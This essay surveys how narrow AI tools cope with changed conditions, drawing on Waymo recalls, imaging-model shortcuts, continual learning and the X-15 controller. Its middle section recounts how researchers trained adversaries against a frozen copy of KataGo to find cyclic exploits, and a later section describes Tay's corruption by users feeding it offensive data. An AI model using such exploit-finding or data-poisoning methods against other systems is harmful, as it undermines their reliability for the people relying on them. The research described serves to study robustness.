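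The extra information should help, because a car at a dark signal can't tell from its cameras whether one light has failed or a third of the city has lost power. But when cars cross with fewer checks, people review fewer decisions on a day when the streets are unusually chaotic. California has since given public officials a more direct remedy in new rules that let them order a company to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

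### Closed lanes and unfamiliar hospitals

Waymo's self-driving cars repeatedly drove into roadworks in 2026, including at closures the authorities had planned in advance. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, describes the early incidents. In Phoenix, in one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

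On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction zones. A passenger in one told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

The filing gives two possible causes, which may have acted together. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car that doesn't recognise the cones needs better perception, but one that recognises them and drives between them to avoid something else needs different priorities. The repair addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871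 vehicles.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came after a further software update on 6 November, which was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

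California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The recall documents date three incidents to 9 November, and it is unclear whether these are the same ones. The incident counts show that the June repair was incomplete, but they can't show whether it made such incidents rarer without the number of freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

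Medical software can fail less visibly, by continuing to give confident answers at a hospital where they are less accurate. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but 0.815 on images from a third. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

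The likely reason is that the network had learned to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. About 34% of the images from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, and a network could identify the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients in the original data by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, but this shortcut was useless at a third hospital.

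More recent work suggests such shortcuts are hard to remove for good. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied imaging models that used signs of a patient's age, sex or race as shortcuts. Corrections that reduced unfair differences in accuracy on data like the training data often failed to do so at new sites. A hospital therefore can't rely on a correction just because it worked at another hospital.

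### When a police officer overrides the signs

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol vehicles were running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more police cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, usually so that someone can clear debris or an accident ahead. Rivers reports that a Waymo car tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

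During the traffic break, the police replaced the usual rules with their own for a few minutes, although the signs and speed limit hadn't changed and the lanes were open. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He argues that driving is partly a social activity in which people improvise an order when the usual one breaks down.

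Waymo's cars have also had trouble with officers who direct traffic by hand. One collision occurred after a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An order to stop still applies when a lorry passes between the driver and the officer. A car that acted only on what it could see at that moment would disregard the order while the officer was hidden, so it needs in-episode adaptation to keep following it.

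School buses pose a similar problem, because drivers in the United States may have to stop for a bus with flashing red lights. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars had stopped for a bus, or begun to stop, and then moved on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

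Teaching a car to obey anyone who waves at it would create new problems. Hogan asks what should happen if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway outside its approved scope. In the second case, the car's designers need to decide in advance whether it should obey the officer or stay within that scope.

### Better software and a smaller scope

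California's DMV responded to the incidents by barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to the public. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

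Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. It had allowed its cars on them in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, it filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned how the cars respond to officers directing traffic, for which Waymo had completed a software update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a repair for that problem, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

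The company had used the same approach to floods. On 20 April, an empty car came to impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The car had the information it needed but responded wrongly, so better sensors would not have corrected the fault.

On the same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to narrow its cars' approved scope, excluding times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the final repair was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

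Restricting the cars' scope was much faster than repairing their software. The flood restriction began on the day of the incident, but 37 days passed between the meeting that led to the second freeway restriction, on 19 May, and the cars' return to freeways. A restriction can also begin before engineers understand the cause of a fault.

The company still has to recognise in time which conditions to exclude, and a storm on 18 November showed how difficult this can be. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. One car still blocked traffic at a flooded intersection in San Francisco, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes traffic jams around cars that couldn't get through the water. Waymo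 suspended the service at about 11 a.m. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* attributes the suspension to heavy rain and local flooding.

When forecasters predicted more storms for Thanksgiving week, Waymo announced that it would pause service from 23 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This meant its cars didn't have to recognise flooded streets, but it also stopped every ride in the area, including those on dry streets.

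### Opponents who search for gaps

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that a change of opponent was enough to make a superhuman program lose almost every game of Go. The board game seems ideal for a narrow tool because its rules never change, each turn allows a limited set of moves, and only the opponent can vary. The best programs play it far better than any human.

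The researchers targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

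The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, that is, without looking ahead at possible future moves. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result.

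A new adversary found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary led KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the ring. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 test games against the version with the passing rule when that version played without search. It still won 72% of games against the original version when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players.

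The adversary was such a poor Go player that even amateurs could beat it. Human experts also learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents therefore gave little indication of how it would do against an opponent that played strangely.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had started some training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these versions. One learned an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and others used new forms of the cyclic attack.

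For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but it remained vulnerable to the last adversary and to another the researchers trained separately. The table gives the adversaries' win rates before and after these two defences. More search generally makes KataGo harder to beat, so rows with different amounts of search aren't directly comparable.

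| Version of KataGo | Type of attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
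| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the version it beat. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The new program reached professional level but also lost to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent is its equal may never explore certain positions.

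The repairs made some attacks harder, but KataGo learned to resist particular examples without learning the general idea. Training on one variation of the cyclic attack didn't protect it from the next, even though people find the variations about equally easy to defend against.

Waymo's closed-lane incidents look similar because they also continued after a repair. But roadworks don't adapt to defeat a car's software, while KataGo's adversaries could practise against a copy of it as often as they needed. A tool would be harder to attack if its opponents had no copy, though the cyclic attack also worked against other Go programs, which suggests that an attacker could sometimes practise on a similar system instead.

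### Whether people would do better

All these cases suggest that a tool's high skill in ordinary conditions doesn't establish its competence in changed ones. Whether a human would have done better differs between Go and driving. In Go, the evidence favours humans, at least on this one weakness, because amateurs beat the adversary that beat KataGo, though the same amateurs would lose to KataGo in a normal game.

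For driving, the available comparisons favour Waymo overall. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites in his article on the recalls. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also cites company figures of 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries and 91% fewer that cause serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in these results, and even if they are correct, they are averages over all its driving, most of which takes place in ordinary conditions.

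An average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles everywhere, while a driverless car has 1 on ordinary roads and 50 in construction zones. If 1% of its miles are in construction zones, its overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50, or 1.49 crashes per million miles. This is 85% lower than the human rate, even though the car crashes five times as often as human drivers do in construction zones. These numbers are invented, but a designer would need real ones to decide whether to keep a car out of construction zones.

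Crash rates also omit most of what went wrong in these cases. The autumn's closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, and a car that blocks a street during a power cut may never hit another vehicle. A fair comparison would need to include how often human drivers enter closed lanes or ignore an officer's signals, per mile driven in such conditions, but neither the flood filing nor the July filing on construction zones includes a rate for human drivers. Hogan's belief that any other driver would have stayed behind the police is plausible, but he bases it mainly on his own experience.

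The power cut is similarly hard to judge. Human drivers coped better than the robotaxis at the intersections where the robotaxis stopped, since people drove around them. But Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of traffic lights that were out, and human drivers were stuck in it too.

There is even less evidence that a more general AI model would have done better, because none of these cases compares one with the narrow tool that failed. Breadth alone doesn't seem to protect a model against a determined opponent. Tseng and colleagues point out that large language models, which are far more general than KataGo, also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them.

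## Should a narrow tool keep learning after it is deployed?

Waymo responded to the closed-lane incidents by updating its whole fleet's software and, when that wasn't enough, keeping the cars off freeways. A car that learned from its own mistakes might have adjusted within a day. Whether the change would have been an improvement depends on what the car learned from and who checked the result.

A tool can cope with change in three main ways, and a designer can combine all three. With in-episode adaptation, the tool adjusts its behavior within an episode while its weights stay frozen. With on-device learning, each copy changes its own weights as it works. With central retraining, the maker gathers data from every copy, trains a new version, tests it and releases it, and the weights then stay frozen until the next release.

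### A robot that works out what it is walking on

A four-legged robot's only job may be to walk, but its load, its motors and the ground all vary. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) taught such a robot to adjust within a fraction of a second without changing its neural network's weights. They trained it entirely in simulation, because a robot that practised on real rocks would fall and damage itself before it learned much.

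Their simulator varied the physics at random. The load ranged from 0 to 6 kilograms and the motors from 90% to 110% of normal strength. Friction ranged from almost none to very high, and conditions could change in the middle of a run. Training had two phases:

1. The simulator gives the robot the true conditions as 17 numbers, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor. One network compresses these into 8 numbers. A second network, the walking policy, combines the 8 numbers with the robot's posture and its last action, and chooses a target position for each of 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, with rewards for moving forward and penalties for wasted effort and hard impacts.
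2. A real robot can't look up the friction of the ground, so a third network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half-second of movement. This is possible because the same command moves a joint differently under a heavy load or on a slippery floor. The simulator supplies the correct answer for comparison. In this phase the robot walks using the module's own estimates, errors included, so the module also learns from stumbles.

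The researchers then froze all the weights and put the system on a real robot. The module revises its estimate 10 times a second, and the policy chooses an action 100 times a second.

They also compared the method with several alternatives in simulation, under conditions that varied slightly more widely than in training and changed more often.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Policy that receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
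| Adaptation module estimates the 8 numbers | 73.5% |
| Robust policy, which ignores the conditions | 62.4% |
| Module estimates the physical conditions directly | 56.5% |
| Same policy with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Search for the best 8 numbers by trial in the new conditions | 41.7% |

Under the robust policy, the robot walked cautiously in all conditions, a compromise like the single fixed setting for the valve. The method in the last row is the closest to learning after deployment. It used 40,000 samples of experience in the new conditions, but the conditions kept changing before it could adapt to them. The robot did worse with the adaptation module switched off than it did under the robust policy, so a tool that relies on an estimate needs a fallback for when the estimate is unavailable.

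The module's estimate shifted when the real robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, and the robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. It also carried 12 kilograms, twice the largest load in training, and walked down outdoor stairs in 70% of trials, although the simulation had no stairs. These percentages come from few trials, only five for each indoor test. The robot had no camera, and it sometimes fell after a sudden drop or when rocks obstructed several legs.

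In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used a similar approach at OpenAI. They gave the policy a memory and trained it in automatically generated simulations of increasing difficulty. They report clear signs that the policy had learned how to learn, meaning that it adapted during a trial without a separate module for doing so.

*AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay on gwern.net, explains that this works because the policy never trains in exactly the same environment twice. It has to discover quickly how its body behaves each time, and the real world is then one more variation. A kitten must practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, but a robot's maker can copy trained weights into every new body, leaving only small differences for the robot to work out.

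### Learning from unlabelled data

In-episode adaptation is less reliable when a change resembles nothing in the training data. If the hospital buys a very different scanner, its tumour-finding software may need new weights before any doctor has labelled the new images. Test-time adaptation methods update a model's weights using only the unlabelled data it receives in use.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) used the model's confidence as the training signal. For each image, the model assigns a probability *p* to each possible answer, and the entropy of its prediction is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*. If the model gives "tumour" 60% and "no tumour" 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.47 bits, and at 100% and 0%, it is zero.

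After each batch of images, Tent slightly adjusts some of the network's weights to lower the entropy of its predictions. It changes only the weights that scale and shift signals inside the network, which are less than 1% of the total. It also recalculates the averages used to standardise those signals, so a scanner that makes every image darker has less effect.

Lowering the entropy can reduce errors because confident predictions are more often correct. The researchers also found that entropy rises as images become more corrupted. If the software is still right about most images from the new scanner, making it more confident across a whole batch will probably strengthen distinctions it already draws correctly.

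On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating the averages alone. When a model trained on photographs of house numbers was used to read handwritten digits, Tent reduced its error rate from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass through the data.

In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the model's error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The model was already wrong about most of the images, so making it more confident presumably reinforced its mistakes.

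### How self-training collapses

Entropy is also zero when a model gives the same answer to every image with complete confidence. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) identifies this as the reason models collapse onto a single answer. If 10% of the hospital's patients have tumours, software that always reports "no tumour" with complete confidence is right 90% of the time and has the lowest possible entropy, which is what it is trained to achieve. The collapse would look like steady improvement to a hospital that monitored only the software's confidence.

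*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the model: shifting the scores for every image towards the same answer, and inflating all the scores. If a model scores "tumour" 1 and "no tumour" 0, the usual conversion to probabilities gives 73% and 27%. Multiplying both scores by five gives 99.3% and 0.7%, although the model has learned nothing about tumours.

Collapse may follow a period of real improvement. *RDumb* (2023) demonstrates this with a simple linear model. When the new conditions add a certain kind of noise, entropy minimisation first moves the model to settings with high accuracy, then to settings with lower entropy and low accuracy. A short trial could therefore show a benefit and end before the damage began.

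*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that any model trained on its own noisy predictions eventually collapses. Most of the methods it compared failed or collapsed on the hardest level of a benchmark built from long streams of corrupted images. One remedy is to return the model to its original weights at regular intervals, typically every 1,000 steps. Regular resets prevented failure and collapse on the hardest level but made one of the stronger methods less accurate on the easier levels. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule may reset the model too early, discarding useful adaptation, or too late, after the model has already collapsed.

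Better timing may reduce that drawback. But a reset requires a frozen copy of the model, so these on-device methods still depend on the version the makers tested.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A tool that receives correct answers avoids learning from its own guesses. The village pump controller, for example, can compare yesterday's forecast of demand with yesterday's meter reading. But when a neural network trains on new data, it can still lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

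As a simple example, suppose the controller forecasts demand as *b* on ordinary days and *b + m* on market days. It has correctly learned that *b* is 120 cubic metres and *m* is 40, so it forecasts 160 for a market day. The village then suspends the market for the winter, and a new dairy opens that uses 30 cubic metres a day but closes on market days. The controller now gets data only from ordinary days, so it raises *b* to 150 and leaves *m* at 40. When the market reopens, the controller forecasts 190, although market-day demand is still 160.

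The model could have stored both facts by also lowering *m* to 10, but none of the winter's data required that change. Mixing old market days into the new training data would have prevented the error. In a large network, many facts can share the same weights, so it is much harder to know which old examples to keep.

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tested this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave a network 2,000 tasks in succession, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, with 250 passes through the set, and then tested it on 200 others. The network kept most of its weights from one task to the next.

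The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network. Each test covered only what the network had just studied, so forgetting does not explain the drop. The same pattern of decline appeared across many network designs and settings. Some standard training techniques made it worse, while a penalty on large weights reduced it considerably.

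They also developed continual backpropagation, which keeps giving new random weights to a small fraction of little-used units. It appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) extended the findings on loss of plasticity to more reinforcement-learning problems.

The experiment is a harsher test than most narrow jobs would be, because its 2,000 tasks were largely unrelated, while a pump controller keeps forecasting demand for the same village. Still, it shows that a network can learn well throughout a product trial and poorly some years later.

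### The big-world argument

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed believe tools must keep learning despite these problems. Their big world hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. According to the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), this means the agent can't represent the best possible policy.

They restate the case in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The world is far more complex than any one agent, since it contains many other agents and much else, so the agent must rely on rough approximations. The best approximation is tuned to the part of the world the agent is in. When the agent reaches a different part, it needs a different approximation, so it has to keep learning.

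Suppose daily demand is 100 cubic metres in winter and 140 in summer, and a pump controller can store only one number to forecast it. If its designers freeze the number at 120, the forecast is wrong by 20 all year. If the controller keeps updating the number, the forecast is wrong mainly when the season changes. But a controller with room for two numbers and a calendar can be right all year without learning anything. The argument for continued learning therefore depends on how much the tool can store compared with what its job requires.

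*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal version of the hypothesis that holds for agents of any size. It treats the agent as a program running inside its environment, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

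That result depends on the agent's goal, which is to maximise "interactivity", a measure of its ability to keep changing its behaviour by learning new predictions. It is unsurprising that an agent with this goal must never stop learning. A pump controller, by contrast, has to keep a tank from running dry, and once it can do that in all the conditions it will meet, further complexity brings no benefit. In the paper's experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

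The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a more optimistic view of frozen models. On this view, different models' internal representations converge as the models improve, so an agent trained broadly enough in simulation might work in the real world without further learning. The thesis acknowledges that the big world hypothesis describes most real problems today.

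The Sequoia interviewers raised self-driving cars as a counterexample, since some newer companies train their cars mainly in simulation and then refine them. Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator, find where it differed from reality and correct it, and asked whether the only problems worth solving are those where someone can pay for such a team. This is a good objection if the aim is an agent that can do anything, but a taxi company with thousands of cars doing the same job can afford the team.

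Javed also gave a harder case for frozen tools. People who lose their sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but they can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. The walking robot could adapt to weak motors because its designers had simulated them. If a robot lost a sensor and nobody had simulated that loss, in-episode adaptation might not be enough, and someone or something would have to change its weights.

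### Language models and pooled experience

Sutton and Javed don't consider a language model's adaptation within an episode sufficient, because its weights never change. Javed calls the lack of continual learning in such models "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Updating a whole model on one example harms its previous knowledge, and he doesn't think developers could fix this by applying his and Sutton's methods to an existing model. He thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch.

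Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes letting the network learn a separate rate of change for each weight, and combining this with something like continual backpropagation. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop such methods, and hope to have a new generation of them within a couple of years. So in 2026 even two of the strongest advocates of continual learning regard it as unfinished for large models.

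The interview's working example, Cursor's code-completion tool Tab, is closer to central retraining. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from many Tab users and makes one update from the whole batch. He accepts that this can work but considers it inefficient for someone who wants to teach a personal copy something specific. A company with a router assistant, however, probably wants every customer to get the same answer.

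Pooling experience is especially useful for rare events. Suppose a taxi encounters a certain kind of roadworks once in 100,000 hours and drives 3,000 hours a year. One taxi would encounter it about once in 33 years, but a fleet of 4,000 would encounter it about 120 times a year. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* extends Drexler's case for upgrades that draw on many copies, arguing that robots which share all their experience may need little ability to learn individually.

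Central retraining also makes testing easier. To be 95% confident that a serious failure happens less than once in a million hours, testers need about three million hours without one. They can spread those hours across a fleet if every car runs the same frozen version. If each of 4,000 cars changes its weights every night, the fleet has 4,000 different versions the next morning, and the previous day's results don't exactly apply to any of them.

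Updating a tool through releases causes delay, and a bad release reaches every copy. Testing may not catch the fault, as Waymo found when its cars entered closed lanes again after the June repair. But its engineers could at least count incidents before and after a particular version and withdraw all the cars at once.

### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight controller, the MH-96. The controller adjusted its own gains, which determine how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error in the aircraft's motion. The right gains vary greatly during a flight because control surfaces have much less effect in thin air.

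According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller monitored its own output for oscillations at around half a cycle per second, a sign of approaching instability. It lowered the gains when it detected these oscillations and raised the gains when it did not. Pilots rated the aircraft as good as or better than the two with fixed-gain systems, particularly during re-entry.

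On 15 November 1967, that aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the sequence. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began arcing electrically, which disturbed the aircraft's systems. The nose drifted to the right, and about three minutes later Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, and 17 seconds after that, the aircraft started to break up.

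A NASA history states that the MH-96 caused the break-up, while NASA (2015) describes the controller as a contributor to an accident that began with the electrical fault. These accounts are compatible. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations created the loads that destroyed the aircraft, but also that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when malfunctions appeared. Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required.

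Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with one control surface made 80% less effective. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability recovered. They infer that all of the nearly 200 flights would have been safe with the modern design. That conclusion is too strong, because the simulation didn't reproduce some events, including Adams's recovery from the spin. The result does suggest that the fault lay in the MH-96's way of adapting and that other adaptive controllers need not share it.

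The MH-96 adjusted itself during a flight by a fixed rule, which is closer to in-episode adaptation than to learning over months. A frozen rule for adapting can therefore fail too. Both Tent and the MH-96 relied on indirect signals: Tent uses confidence as a sign of accuracy, and the MH-96 used the absence of oscillation as a signal to raise the gains.

NASA later added a limited adaptive part to a fixed-gain controller for its Space Launch System rocket. The adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended motion and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, engineers tested it on a fighter jet over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

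### Tay and the people who taught it

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain young Americans, on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes extensive preparation, including filters, studies with diverse groups of users and tests under various conditions. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people in China used. It attributed Tay's failure to a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it had overlooked.

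Tay is less clear evidence of what happens when a system learns from the public than people often claim. In its post, Microsoft didn't identify the vulnerability or explain how Tay learned. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive messages of its own. A chatbot with frozen weights could also parrot users if its designers let them dictate its replies.

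If Tay did learn from the conversations, its attackers were choosing its training data. Attackers can also contribute to the data a company collects for central retraining, but the company then has time to discard suspicious data and test the new version before releasing it. When a tool learns immediately from anyone who talks to it, the next customer may be the first person to notice that it has learned something bad.

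### Matching the method to the change

It helps to consider first how long a new condition lasts. If it will pass before a retrained system can be tested and released, as with ice under a robot's foot, central retraining can't help. In-episode adaptation is then the better choice, as long as training covered something similar. It can be suitable even when errors are serious, because testers can try the frozen system on many sequences of conditions beforehand. The X-15 shows why developers should also limit how far the system can adjust and make it easy to switch off.

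Central retraining is better when a change lasts for months, affects many copies of the tool and could cause serious mistakes. Examples are a new model of scanner in hundreds of hospitals and a new style of road sign. If a regulator must approve each version, the change has to last even longer to justify the wait.

On-device learning is most useful when a change is lasting but affects only one copy, such as the new dairy's effect on one village. It also needs prompt, correct feedback and errors that cost little. Suppose an outdated forecast costs *c* dollars a day, a tested release would take *T* days, and the controller could learn the new pattern in *d* days. If learning has a probability *p* of going wrong, at a cost of *L* dollars, it is worthwhile when *c(T − d)* is greater than *pL*.

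If the outdated forecast wastes $5 of electricity a day and would take 60 days to correct through a release but 10 through learning, letting the controller learn saves the village $250. With a 1% chance of a failure that costs $10,000, the expected loss is $100, so learning is worthwhile. If a failure would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000, and the village should wait for the release. A float switch that keeps the tank from running dry could reduce *L*, the loss from a failure, enough to make learning worthwhile again.

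For some changes, none of these methods works. A flood may be unlike anything in a car's training, end before engineers can release an update, and be too dangerous for the car to learn about by driving into it. The remaining option is to keep the car out of the water, as Waymo did when it narrowed its cars' scope.

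## Does a narrow tool need curiosity?

A tool can wait for information about a change, or it can act to get it. The village pump controller could run the pump for five minutes at noon just to measure how much water it delivers. A taxi could edge forward to see past a parked van, and the router assistant could ask whether the amber light is blinking. People often do such things out of curiosity, so an adaptive tool might seem to need curiosity too.

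### Three senses of curiosity

"Curiosity" can mean behaviour that seeks information, an inner drive behind that behaviour, or valuing knowledge as an end in itself. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that these occur together in humans because of how human brains happen to work. Any system that predicts and steers the world well has to investigate things it doesn't understand. Humans do so partly because they feel an impulse to investigate, enjoy following it, and tend to approve of that enjoyment. A system built differently could investigate without the impulse, the enjoyment or the approval.

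People sometimes seek information without feeling any drive to do so, as when they read a dull tax guide to fill in a form. They can also feel a drive to seek information without valuing it. Someone may feel compelled to check a phone every few minutes and still think it a waste of time. The supplement compares curiosity with a chess player's care for pawns. A player can protect pawns whenever that helps win the game, and may well play worse if sentimentally attached to them.

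The pump controller could likewise run its noon test because its designers scheduled one, or because it calculated that the result would be worth the electricity. Neither reason requires it to value knowledge as an end. A bounded-purpose tool that did would have a second goal besides its job. A taxi with that goal might detour down a newly opened road and make its passenger miss a train.

### What a piece of information is worth

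The value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before acting, compared with acting without it. Suppose the pump's motor draws slightly more current than usual, and there is a 0.1 probability that a bearing is failing. Ignoring a real fault costs $50 in repairs. Running the pump slowly overnight prevents the damage but costs $8, whether or not there is a fault.

Without further information, ignoring the reading costs 0.1 × $50 = $5 on average. The precaution costs $8, so the controller should ignore the reading. With a perfect check, the controller would take the precaution only when the bearing was failing, at an average cost of 0.1 × $8 = $0.80. The check is worth up to $5 − $0.80 = $4.20.

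If the probability of a fault is only 0.01, ignoring the reading costs $0.50 on average. Knowing for certain whether there is a fault reduces this to $0.08, so the check is worth $0.42. If the check costs $1, the controller should make it in the first case but skip it in the second, however odd the reading looks.

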